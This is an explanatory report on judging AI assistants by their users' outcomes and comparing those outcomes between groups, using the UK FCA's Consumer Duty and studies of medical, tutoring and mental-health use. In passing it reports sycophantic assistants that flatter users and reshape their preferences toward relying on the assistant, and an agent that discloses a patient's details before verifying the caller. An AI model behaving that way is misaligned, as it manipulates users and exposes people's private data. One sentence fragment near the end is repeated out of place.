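# Measuring whether deployed AI assistants produce good outcomes for different groups of users

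## Judging an AI assistant by what happens to its users

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that a company offers to the public or to workers. People ask these systems for help with homework, medical symptoms, debts and legal letters. Developers and outside testers mostly judge an assistant by asking it questions and having a human grader or a second AI model mark the replies for accuracy, safety or helpfulness. Those marks measure the quality of the replies, but not whether the student passed the exam, the patient saw a doctor in time, or the borrower ended the year owing less.

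An outcome is a change in a user's situation that using the assistant contributes to, such as a change in health, learning, money or wellbeing. Outcomes are harder to measure than answers because they come later and mostly happen outside the product. They also vary between people, so an assistant might serve fluent English speakers well and people writing in their second language badly. A user group is a set of users who share a feature such as language, age, education, health, subscription or pattern of use. A differential outcome is a difference in outcomes between groups using the same product.

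UK financial firms already have a legal duty to monitor their customers' outcomes and compare them between groups. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how these firms treat customers, has required this since July 2023.

### Four levels of evaluation

Suppose a man owes £6,000 on credit cards at 20% interest and is repaying it over two years at about £305 a month. He asks an assistant whether a five-year consolidation loan at 12% would lower his payments. The loan would lower them to about £133 a month but increase the total interest he pays from roughly £1,330 to £2,010. An evaluator can judge the assistant's part in this at four levels, observing something different at each.

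A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. Turn-level evaluation scores each reply separately, and the evaluator sees only that turn. A reply saying that the loan would cut the payment to £133 is correct and would earn a good mark for accuracy, though a stricter grader might take marks off because it omits the total interest. In either case, the grader doesn't learn whether the man took the loan. The method is cheap, and testers can repeat it after every change to the system. They don't need real users because they can write the questions themselves.

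At the level of the conversation, the evaluator reads the whole exchange. The evaluator can also see whether the assistant asked about the man's income before recommending anything, whether it contradicted itself ten messages later, and whether he had to ask the same question three times or gave up. If he closes with thanks or a five-star rating, the evaluator has an indicator, which is something that stands in for an outcome and is easier to observe. The rating reflects what he thought of the advice that evening, before he had made any payments.

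User-level evaluation follows a person across all their conversations with the assistant and outside them. For a man in debt, evaluators might record his balance after a year, the payments he missed, and perhaps how he sleeps. Little of this appears in the assistant's logs, so evaluators have to ask him or, with his permission, consult other records. His balance alone doesn't show whether the assistant helped, because he might have cleared the debt anyway. The treatment effect is the difference between his outcome with the assistant and the outcome he would have had without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same man, so evaluators estimate treatment effects by comparing people who used the assistant with similar people who did not.

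At the fourth level, the population, the evaluator looks across all users to see how many ended up better or worse off, and who they were. Population-level monitoring means repeatedly estimating how often outcomes or indicators occur, across all users and within groups, so that evaluators can detect a change after a new release. A team that follows 200 people will probably miss a harm that affects one user in 2,000, since there is about a 90% chance that none of the 200 suffers it, yet the same rate among ten million users means 5,000 cases.

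Evaluators still need the other levels alongside population figures, which may show that users over 70 end up worse off but not why. To find the reason, someone has to read the assistant's replies in the conversations.

### What an average can hide

The simplest population figure is an average, which can conceal a group that the product harms. Suppose evaluators measure wellbeing on a 100-point scale and know the product's effect on every user. If nine in ten users gain 2 points and one in ten loses 8, the average is still a gain of 1 point.

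| Group | Share of users | Change per user | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who gain | 90% | +2 points | +1.8 |
| Users who lose | 10% | −8 points | −0.8 |
| All users | 100% | | +1.0 |

The mean is a gain of 1 point, the same as for a product that helped every user by 1 point. Other common summaries make the product look even better, since the median user gains 2 points and 90% of users are better off. But if the product has ten million users, a million of them are 8 points worse off than they would have been without it.

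The mean can stay positive even when a minority loses far more than the majority gains. In this example, it stays above zero until the minority's loss reaches 18 points, because 0.9 × 2 = 0.1 × 18. If the harmed group made up only 1% of users and everyone else still gained 2 points, the loss would have to reach 198 points to cancel the gain. Because the scale has only 100 points, no harm to that 1% could pull the mean below zero.

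An average can also rise while the harm gets worse. If a new version of the assistant raises the majority's gain to 2.5 points but deepens the minority's loss to 10, the mean rises from 1.0 to 1.25 (0.9 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 10). A developer who tracked only the mean would release the new version as an improvement.

Calculating the figure separately for each group reveals the harm only if it is more common in some of those groups than in others. If the harmed tenth are people in a mental-health crisis, and such people are equally common at every age, a breakdown by age shows a gain of 1 point in every age band. The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), a review of how financial firms check on their customers, likewise cautions against pooling all records on vulnerable customers, its term for people whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. Customers in poor health and customers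 short of money may face different obstacles, and a pooled figure makes those harder to see.

### From checking procedures to checking outcomes

Conduct regulation governs how firms treat their customers. Separate rules cover firms' financial soundness, such as how much capital a bank must hold against losses. A solvent bank can still sell a pensioner an investment she does not understand.

A regulator can police that sale with a procedural rule that requires the bank to hand over a certain document, obtain a signature and keep a record. Inspectors can verify these steps from the files, and the bank knows when it has done enough. But the bank can complete every step and still give the pensioner a document she cannot follow and a product that does not suit her. A rule about outcomes requires that she understand the document and that the product meet her needs. Compliance is then harder to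 check, and the bank is less certain what will satisfy the inspector.

The UK changed its approach because of doubts about its existing rules. *Publication alert*, a summary of the reform by the consultancy Management Solutions, traces it to a 2018 FCA discussion paper, which took up stakeholders' concerns that the framework might not be adequate given the amount of harm in retail markets. The Financial Services Act 2021 then required the FCA to consult on a duty of care. The FCA consulted twice that year, published final rules in July 2022 and brought them into force in July 2023 as the Consumer Duty.

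The FCA has given practical reasons for preferring outcomes. Its *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) argues that high-level expectations can cover products that do not yet exist. The FCA's *Consumer Duty* (2026), a consultation paper on amending the rules, adds that the Duty lets the FCA step in when it finds harm without first writing a new rule, and has allowed it to remove some prescriptive standards. The same paper acknowledges that some wholesale firms, which deal mainly with other financial businesses, applied the Duty far more widely than the FCA intended, perhaps because they could not tell from such general wording where their obligations stopped.

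The Duty was more a change of emphasis than a clean break. UK firms already had to treat customers fairly and communicate clearly under two older principles, and many detailed disclosure rules remain in force alongside the Duty. The FCA added a general standard, which it describes as "higher and more exacting" than those two principles, and required firms to find out whether their customers were doing well.

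### The Consumer Duty and its monitoring rule

The Duty's overarching rule is the Consumer Principle, that "a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Retail customers are broadly individual consumers and some small businesses and charities. The FCA's *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty*, the rulebook chapter that sets out the principle in detail, justifies a high level of protection on the grounds that customers usually have a weak bargaining position, are prone to cognitive and behavioural biases, may lack experience of the product, and often don't know things that the firm knows. Under the principle, a firm has three general obligations: to act in good faith, to avoid causing foreseeable harm, and to enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives.

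More detailed rules then cover four areas, which the FCA calls the four outcomes:

- Products and services. A firm designs each product for a defined set of customers, checks that the design does not adversely affect groups among them, and takes reasonable steps to see that it reaches the people it suits.
- Price and value. The price must bear a reasonable relationship to the benefits the customer gets, a standard known as fair value.
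- Consumer understanding. Customers get the information they need, at the right time, to make properly informed decisions.
- Consumer support. Customers get the help they need and meet no unreasonable barriers when they want to complain, switch or leave.

The word "outcome" has a looser meaning here than in the definition at the start. Clear information and a working helpline are things a firm provides. They make a good result more likely, but they are not changes in the customer's health, savings or peace of mind. A firm could do well in all four areas and still not know whether its customers were better off for dealing with it.

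The Duty also does not guarantee good results. It requires a firm to do what a prudent firm in the same line of business could reasonably do, given its customers' needs. A mortgage carries a risk of repossession, and most investments can lose money. If such a risk materialises, the firm has not broken the rules, provided it reasonably believed that the customer understood and accepted the risk.

The FCA's *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes* requires a firm to regularly monitor what customers experience from its products, communications and support. At a minimum, the monitoring must let the firm determine how customers fare in each of the four areas. It must also let the firm see, for each product it makes or sells, whether one group of customers is getting "different outcomes compared to another group" with the same product. That requirement, paragraph 2A.9.10R(2), dates from 31 July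 2023, and the FCA left it in place when it last updated the section on 26 June 2026.

The firm must have processes for tracing the root causes of any failure in the four areas. If one group is receiving worse outcomes than another from the same product, the firm must take "appropriate action to address the situation". This rule refers to *worse* outcomes, whereas the monitoring rule requires firms to look for *different* ones. In its 2022 guidance, the FCA accepted that outcomes can differ between groups for many reasons, but said that a firm may be breaching the Duty if results are systematically poorer for a group, such as vulnerable customers or people who share a characteristic protected by equality law.

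A lending example that the FCA proposes to add to its guidance illustrates the sequence. A lender offers short-term unsecured credit through a broker to people who have little access to mainstream loans. The lender might find through monitoring that the least financially resilient customers are the most likely to roll the loan over and incur repeated late fees, so their total cost climbs quickly. The average borrower's cost could still look acceptable. If the lender considers that its charges contribute to the problem, it should take reasonable steps within its role, such as cutting or removing the charges, contacting struggling borrowers earlier, or working with the broker to change how customers apply.

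PRIN 2A.9 leaves much to the firm's judgement. It does not specify which groups to compare, which statistic to use, how large a gap must be to count, or a fixed timetable. How often a firm monitors depends on its role, product and target market. This flexibility suits a rule that covers both large banks and two-person advice firms, but it also lets firms collect figures without learning much from them, and the FCA found in 2026 that some had done so. In a consultation that closed in September 2026, the FCA proposed to focus each firm's monitoring on its own role and activities in the chain of companies behind a product. It expects to make any new rules in the first quarter of 2027.

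### Whom the rules bind

The Consumer Duty binds financial firms, not the makers of general-purpose AI assistants. It covers the regulated activities, and activities ancillary to them, of firms authorised under UK law on financial services, payments or electronic money, so a company does not come under it merely by offering the public a chatbot that will discuss mortgages. A bank that puts an assistant into its own app stays responsible for the support its customers receive. The bank's technology supplier is in a different position, because a firm in the chain comes within the Duty by having material influence over customers' outcomes, and the FCA's guidance gives a firm that only provides IT systems as an example of one without such influence.

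How the FCA's regulatory perimeter, the legal line around the activities it regulates, applies to AI is in dispute. The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated financial advice. Fatchett (2026) argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", while acknowledging genuine legal complications. Grice (2026) reported in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* that the regulator urged AI providers in October 2026 to do more to protect consumers.

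The FCA's board has already received a recommendation to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter". It is the first of seven priority recommendations in the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), which followed the board's request that Sheldon Mills, an executive director, examine how AI could transform retail finance by 2030. In its foreword, *The Mills Review* describes the Consumer Duty's outcomes-based approach as the right foundation for that work and cautions against rushing to write rules.

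## What counts as a good outcome, and why good answers do not guarantee one

An outcome must be a change in the user's situation. A clear explanation of a tenancy agreement is not an outcome, because it has not changed anything for the tenant yet. If the explanation then helps the tenant get the deposit back, that counts. If the landlord would have returned the money anyway, the assistant did not contribute to the result, however good its reply was.

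The definition leaves open whether a change is good or bad. An evaluator needs a separate standard for that, and people disagree about who should set it.

### Measures that stand in for outcomes

Evaluators usually measure things that are easier to observe than outcomes. They grade the answers, check whether the user completed a task, ask how satisfied the user was, record how long the user stayed, or look for signs of risk in the conversation. Under the Consumer Duty, some financial firms have similarly reported their own activity instead of outcomes. Any of these measures can improve while the user's situation stays the same or gets worse.

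An AI agent can answer correctly and complete its task but still fail seriously. *All Required, In Order* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a call about health insurance. The caller asks for a patient's copay, the part of a bill that the patient pays, and the agent correctly replies that it is $25 after the deductible. The agent then gives out the patient's date of birth before asking the caller to confirm who they are, so it may have disclosed private details to a stranger.

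Satisfaction ratings have a different weakness. People tend to ask about things they do not know, which makes it hard for them to notice mistakes. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the assistants in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three assistants favourably and about the same. The sample was small and the laypeople were mostly young and well educated, so the size of this gap among the general public is uncertain.

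Time spent with an assistant is hard to interpret, because a long session may mean that the assistant is useful or that the user can't get a straight answer. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a four-week study of 981 people in which those who used an assistant more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising. This doesn't establish that heavy use made them lonely, since lonelier people may have used the assistant more, but it does make minutes of use a poor sign of wellbeing.

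Risk signals are signs of danger in the text, such as a mention of suicide. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations in a given week with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. In a UK survey by the charity Mental Health UK, 9% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health said that an assistant had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These figures measure different things, since OpenAI counted distress in the conversations of all its users, while the charity asked a much narrower group about harm they attributed to the product. Flagging conversations can identify people who may be in trouble, but it does not measure whether the assistant helped or harmed them, and it misses people who never write about their trouble.

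One large trial measured several of these things at once. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians in Kenya to work with or without AI advice and followed 9,691 of their patients. Unlike a consumer assistant, the system advised the clinician, but the trial shows how far measures can diverge:

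| What the researchers measured | Result with AI advice |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' notes and treatment plans | Better: the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher |
| Patient satisfaction | The same: a median score of 4.0 in both groups |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | No significant difference: 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |

It is uncertain whether the system helped patients, although an evaluator who read only the notes would have called it a success. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated an effect between 13 fewer and 1 additional treatment failures per 1,000 patients, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

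People may follow an assistant's advice without benefiting from it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. The advice rarely broke safety guidelines, and 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem later reported following it. But after two to three weeks, the people who had discussed a problem had no better wellbeing than the control group. The trial covered a single session and relied on people's own reports, so it can't rule out benefits from longer use.

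### Users may not get at what the model knows

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a knowledgeable model makes its users better informed. The researchers worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. They recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked each to respond to a scenario as though it were happening to them at home. Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three large language models (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source, such as a web search.

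Given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures, people using a model did no better than the control group.

Most of the loss happened between the model and the user. The gap is about 60 percentage points for conditions and 12 for actions. The gap for actions is smaller largely because the models on their own chose the right action only a little more than half the time, so better communication alone could not have brought users close to a perfect score.

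The press release *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes three problems. Users often did not know which details to provide. Small changes in wording produced very different answers, for example when a user mentioned that a headache had come on "suddenly". The models also often mixed good and bad recommendations, and users could not tell them apart. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that one participant told a model about severe stomach pains but not their location or frequency. The model suggested indigestion, but with those details it would probably have identified gallstones.

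Bean and colleagues also found that two kinds of tests without human users, multiple-choice medical questions and simulated patients (programs that play the part of the user), did not predict these failures. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* therefore recommends systematic testing with human users before any public deployment in healthcare.

Nobody in the trial was ill, so it measured decisions about imagined illness rather than health. The researchers conclude on their project page that people are "better off" without chatbots, which goes further than their finding that chatbot users did no better than the control group.

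The models are also old. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and newer models may do more to draw out missing details. No one appears to have repeated the trial with members of the public and current models, so the 34.5% figure should not be taken as a measure of today's assistants. Newer studies give partial evidence:

- Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, put four scripted cases to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered a single question. In one case the patient was vomiting and had skipped an insulin injection, but none of the three models began by asking about chronic illness or medication. A short instruction to ask questions first eliminated the premature advice in all 12 cases, yet only one model then asked about illness or medication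 in its first reply to the vomiting patient.
- *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the test, which forced a multiple-choice answer and banned clarifying questions. An artificial test can therefore understate an assistant's usefulness as well as overstate it.
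- Real patients used a newer Google chatbot in a study covered by Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on preset safety grounds. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the patients fared better than they would have otherwise.

How much a model helps someone may also depend on what they already know. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 students in which those using a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can recognise an implausible suggestion. The trial used different cases from Bean and colleagues, so the results are not directly comparable. Together, though, they suggest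 that the same product could help trained users much more than untrained ones.

### Help now can cost the user later

An assistant can improve a user's immediate work while weakening their ability to do it alone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. The study ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions covering roughly 15% of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

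The researchers divided the students into three groups for practice. The control group had only textbooks and notes. The second group used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The researchers then tested everyone unaided.

| Group | Practice grades, compared with control | Later unaided grades, compared with control |
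|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Loss largely avoided |

These differences are relative, so if the control students had averaged 40 out of 100 on both tests, students using GPT Base would have averaged about 59 in practice and 33 when working alone. A developer looking only at the practice grades would have concluded that the product helped students learn. GPT Tutor's practice grades were also a poor guide to learning. They were more than double the control group's, but the main benefit of its safeguards was preventing most of the loss when students later worked alone.

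Bastani and colleagues found that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". They tried to get answers from it during practice, so they did less of the work that would have taught them the method.

Unaided exams are useful even if students will have AI for the rest of their lives, because users still need to notice when an AI answer is wrong. Bastani and colleagues argue that this requires skills of their own. Unaided exams also matter as long as schools and employers continue to test people without AI. They may be the wrong test for a calculation that people will always delegate.

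GPT-4 is also an old model, but a more capable one would not necessarily avoid the problem, because it can do even more of a student's work. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools results from many studies, found no significant difference in learning between model versions, even though GPT-4 outperforms its predecessor on reasoning tests. The design of the help may matter more. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 3,793 adults in the UK and US faced decisions prone to common biases, such as continuing to spend on a failing project because they had already spent money on it. AI advice could reduce the biases, but the effect varied with the bias and with how the researchers presented the advice.

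Personal advice can involve a similar trade-off between the present and the future. An assistant that is sycophantic, agreeing with users or flattering them too readily, may be pleasant to talk to after an argument with a friend. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic advice reduced people's intentions to act considerately towards others, and repeated exposure affected their satisfaction with their social lives. A rating at the end of the chat would come too early to capture any effect on the friendship.

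### Signs of trouble build up over a conversation

A user may never state a problem outright. Someone asking for help with coursework might mention in passing that they slept badly, then that they have stopped eating properly, and later that they no longer see friends. Each remark is ordinary on its own, but together they might worry an attentive person. A test that gives the assistant each message separately can't show whether it would notice the pattern.

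Peart and colleagues built an experiment around this difference. Three community mental health support workers in London helped them write nine scenarios, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of severity. The researchers inserted five cues from each scenario into the same scripted conversation, in which a user asks for everyday help such as a reply to a friend or a pasta recipe. One version had all five cues in the user's 21st message, another had one cue in each of messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, and a control version had none.

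The researchers examined the assistant's reply at turn 21, after it had received the same five cues in both versions. They sorted replies into five levels: no acknowledgement of distress, empathy only, a gentle suggestion to seek support, a firm instruction to do so, and putting the user's safety ahead of the task. Two of the support workers independently set the level they would expect in each scenario. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the lower level in the other three. The support workers almost never expected a lower level when the cues were spread out.

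The team ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models in June and July 2026. Four of the models met the support workers' standard far less often when the cues were spread out:

| Model | Met the standard, cues together | Met the standard, cues spread out | At least suggested support, cues spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
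| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The last column shows that some of the very low scores reflect a demanding standard. GPT-5.5 suggested support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but the support workers wanted a stronger response in eight of the nine scenarios. Grok 4.3 more often missed the distress altogether. The share of its replies that didn't acknowledge the distress rose from 1% to 57% when the researchers spread out the cues.

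An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified the replies and could be biased towards the two Claude models. The first author scored 80 replies without knowing how the user had presented the cues and agreed closely with the judge. The main comparison is also between two versions of the same conversation with the same model, so a general bias towards one developer would not explain the gap.

The test conditions differed from ordinary use. The researchers accessed the models directly, with reasoning switched off and without the instructions, memory and safety filters that a consumer product may add. The user's messages were scripted in English and could not change in response to what the assistant said. The study measured the assistant's replies, not what happened to anyone afterwards. A firm instruction to see a doctor helps only if the person goes, and it might put off someone who only wanted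 a recipe.

Even so, the results are relevant to how developers report progress. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5's compliance with the company's rules on delusion, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93%. Peart and colleagues point out that such figures come from conversations in which the distress is clear. An assistant could improve greatly on that test and still fail people who reveal distress indirectly. People express distress differently, for example through anger or bodily complaints, so some groups of users could get much less protection than others.

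### Equal replies, unequal exposure

Groups can also have different experiences when every reply is of equal quality, simply because some people use the assistant more. Suppose 5% of replies are bad, and whether one reply is bad has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through *n* replies without a bad one is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of meeting at least one is therefore:

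1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Replies received | Chance of at least one bad reply | Average number of bad replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |

If 5% of an assistant's replies are bad, a user who receives four replies has a 19% chance of getting at least one bad one. A user who receives 20 is more than three times as likely to get one, and the developer would have to cut the share of bad replies to about 1% to bring that user's risk down to 19%. If people writing in their second language need more turns to make themselves understood, they will get more bad replies even though the assistant is equally reliable for everyone.

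Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, because one wrong assumption about a user's situation may lead to several bad replies. In the extreme case, 5% of users receive only bad replies and the rest receive none. Among users who receive 20 replies, 5% would then get at least one bad reply, compared with 64% if errors were independent, but each of those 5% would get 20. The average is one bad reply per user in both cases. Evaluators therefore need to know how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

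Luettgau and colleagues measured a much lower rate in their trial of personal advice. They judged 0.09% of GPT-4o's replies potentially harmful, and a filter blocked those replies before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one, so after only 20 minutes the risk per person was more than ten times the risk per reply. If the same rate applied independently to each of 1,000 replies a person received in a year, that person would have about a 59% chance of seeing at least one potentially harmful reply.

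Receiving a bad reply is only an indicator of a bad outcome, because the user may ignore the reply or the assistant may correct itself. One wrong drug dose can also do more damage than a hundred bad recipes. And heavy users get more good replies as well as more bad ones, which could leave them better off overall.

### Hard cases for the definition

Users of a companion app, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, may report in satisfaction surveys that they enjoy it. Enjoyment is part of wellbeing, so it counts as an outcome in its own right, and these reports shouldn't be dismissed merely because they come from satisfaction surveys. But the app might also affect users' sleep, spending or friendships, and the effect depends on what they would otherwise have done. A housebound man who would otherwise watch television may gain company from the app, while a student who would otherwise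 go out with friends may lose some. The definition covers all these changes, but it doesn't specify how much enjoyment makes up for a lost friendship.

Users' wish to keep coming back does not settle that question either. Peart and colleagues cite a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults, some of whom used a deliberately sycophantic assistant. By the end, those participants were almost as willing to take a personal problem to the assistant as to the people closest to them. Using the assistant had changed the preference that an evaluator might have relied on to judge it.

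Users can also make informed choices that turn out badly. Suppose an electrician asks an assistant whether to leave a salaried job and start a business. The assistant explains the risks accurately, and he understands them, goes ahead and loses £20,000. If the conversation influenced his decision, the assistant contributed to a bad outcome, but that does not make its advice bad.

A fair evaluation compares outcomes across many people facing similar choices. Suppose 60% of well-informed electricians who start a business gain £30,000 and the other 40% lose £20,000. The average gain is £10,000, so the gamble is reasonable for someone who can afford the loss. Yet of 1,000 who take it, 400 will lose money even if nobody advised them badly. If 550 of 1,000 comparable assistant users lost money, an evaluator would have reason to look for a fault in the advice. The Consumer Duty makes a similar distinction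 for risks that customers knowingly accept.

The definition also leaves out other people. If an assistant helps a user win an argument by deceiving a partner, the user may count that as a success. Changes in the user's situation won't show the partner's loss, so an evaluator would have to measure it separately.

### Who decides what is good for users

The main objection to judging assistants by outcomes is that a technology company should not decide how its users live. Someone may prefer finished homework to a better grasp of algebra, or an evening with a chatbot to an evening with friends. A company that tried to improve its users' lives could end up lecturing adults or steering them towards its own idea of a healthy life.

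Developers already take different positions on this. According to Peart and colleagues, OpenAI's published rules forbid its assistant to override what a user or developer has asked for, while Anthropic asks Claude in its own rules to protect users' interests and volunteer information they would want. Companies can't simply leave the matter to experts either. In another study that Peart and colleagues cite, three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies about mental health and agreed poorly, because they differed over whether to prioritize safety, engagement or cultural context.

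One reply is to measure whether users achieve their own goals. A student could say at the start of term whether she wants to pass an exam or just get through the homework, and an evaluator could later check whether she succeeded. The Consumer Duty similarly requires firms to support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. This approach respects differences between people, but users may not have thought about their goals, and the product may change those goals. It can also hide gaps between groups. If students from poorer schools aim for a pass and others aim for top marks, both groups could meet their goals equally often while the difference in what they learned grew.

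Another reply is to measure only harms that almost everyone would want to avoid, such as a preventable hospital admission, a suicide attempt or losing savings to fraud. Few people would call it paternalistic to count these. But serious harms are rare, so evaluators need very large studies to find them. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as death or hospitalisation would have required more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as they enrolled. Measuring only harms also misses people who fail to benefit, so a product that greatly helped some users and did nothing for most would be recorded only as harmless for all of them.

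An evaluator could combine the two approaches by counting a short list of agreed harms for all users and separately asking a sample of them about their own goals. It could report the results separately, since a single score would hide how much weight each received. Neither measure obliges the developer to overrule users. If a developer found that students who use its homework helper do worse in exams, it could tell them so and let them choose between the ordinary version and one that gives hints.

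## Which groups to compare, and how to identify them

An evaluator can divide users into groups in many ways, and will find a gap in outcomes only if the groups line up with it. One set of groups comes from the law. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, including age, disability, race, religion and sex, and a business that treats customers worse because of one of them may be breaking the law. Groups defined by these characteristics are worth comparing even without a theory of why an assistant would serve some of them worse.

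It is easy to explain why outcomes might differ by language and skill. Language models learn from far more text in English than in Yoruba, so their replies in Yoruba may be worse. Skill includes practice with assistants as well as knowledge of the subject, which may be why the medical students in the rheumatology trial gained so much from using a model.

Providers can group users most exactly by subscription and pattern of use, because their own records contain both. Paying subscribers may get a stronger model, so a gap in outcomes between them and free users could come from the product itself. It could also come from differences in income or in how much people need the tool.

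Grouping people by their pattern of use, such as long sessions or late-night conversations, has another complication because the assistant can influence that pattern. If an assistant encourages some people to talk for hours, it has partly created the group of heavy users, and comparing them with light users won't show how it affected them. Evaluators can reduce this problem by grouping people by their first week of use, before the assistant has had much time to change their habits.

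### The four drivers of vulnerability

The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk on which everyone has a place. Four "drivers" move people towards the riskier end. The FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), based on 17,950 interviews, estimates how many UK adults have characteristics under each:

| Driver | Examples | Share of UK adults, 2024 |
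|---|---|---|
| Health | Physical disability, severe illness, mental health conditions | 9% |
| Life events | Bereavement, job loss, relationship breakdown | 20% |
| Resilience | Low savings, too much debt, low ability to cope with emotional shocks | 26% |
| Capability | Little financial knowledge, poor English or digital skills | 17% |

In the survey, 49% of adults had at least one characteristic, and 37% of those people had characteristics under two or more drivers. That share of adults depends on the definition, and is 44% under the shorter list of characteristics that the FCA originally used. Having a characteristic does not mean that someone will come to harm.

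A category that covers half the population contains people with opposite needs. A recently bereaved accountant may want a short answer and a list of forms to send, while someone who has never understood interest rates may need a longer explanation. Suppose a developer shortens its assistant's replies, and the share of users who solve their problem rises from 60% to 70% among the bereaved but falls from 60% to 50% among people with low capability. If the two groups are the same size, the combined figure for "vulnerable users" stays at 60%, so the developer sees neither change.

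One firm in the FCA's 2026 review pooled its vulnerable customers because it had too few to split them by driver of vulnerability. A firm with 1,000 customers who resembled the UK population would have about 90 with a health characteristic. If 20% of those 90 had a poor outcome, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, enough to hide a substantial gap. A large AI provider would have plenty of users in each category, but it would need a way to identify them.

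Vulnerability also changes over time. In its 2021 guidance, the FCA contrasts a short hospital stay with long-term unemployment, which can reduce a person's savings over years. It estimated that 46% of UK adults had a characteristic of vulnerability in February 2020 and 53% that October, after the pandemic began, although the two figures come from different surveys.

Evaluators need to record when each group label applied to a user, and they should normally assign users to groups at the start of the study period. Suppose an assistant helps 40 of 100 unemployed users find work within six months. An evaluator who selects only users still unemployed at the end will miss those 40, and may conclude that the assistant does not help unemployed users find work.

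### Asking users, or inferring from what they write

AI providers rarely know much about their users. A person can often open an account with little more than an email address and a date of birth, which may be false. Banks know far more about their customers, yet the FCA's 2025 review *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* reported that firms' data was often too coarse to compare groups.

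, a review of how firms treat such customers, the regulator reported that their data was often too coarse to compare groups.

The most direct way to identify users' groups is to ask them. A voluntary survey intrudes little on privacy because users decide what to disclose, but some groups are less likely to answer, which biases the results. For its *Financial Lives* survey, the FCA posts invitations to randomly chosen addresses and offers telephone interviews to people who are not online. Even so, it acknowledges that the survey probably under-represents people who don't use the internet and people with severe illnesses. A survey inside an assistant's app would also miss everyone who had stopped using the product.

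The wording of questions also affects who comes forward. People may not want to be labelled vulnerable, so the FCA advises firms to avoid the word with customers and focus on what might harm them. A provider could ask users whether they find long replies hard to read, which is easier to answer than whether they are vulnerable and more useful for improving the product.

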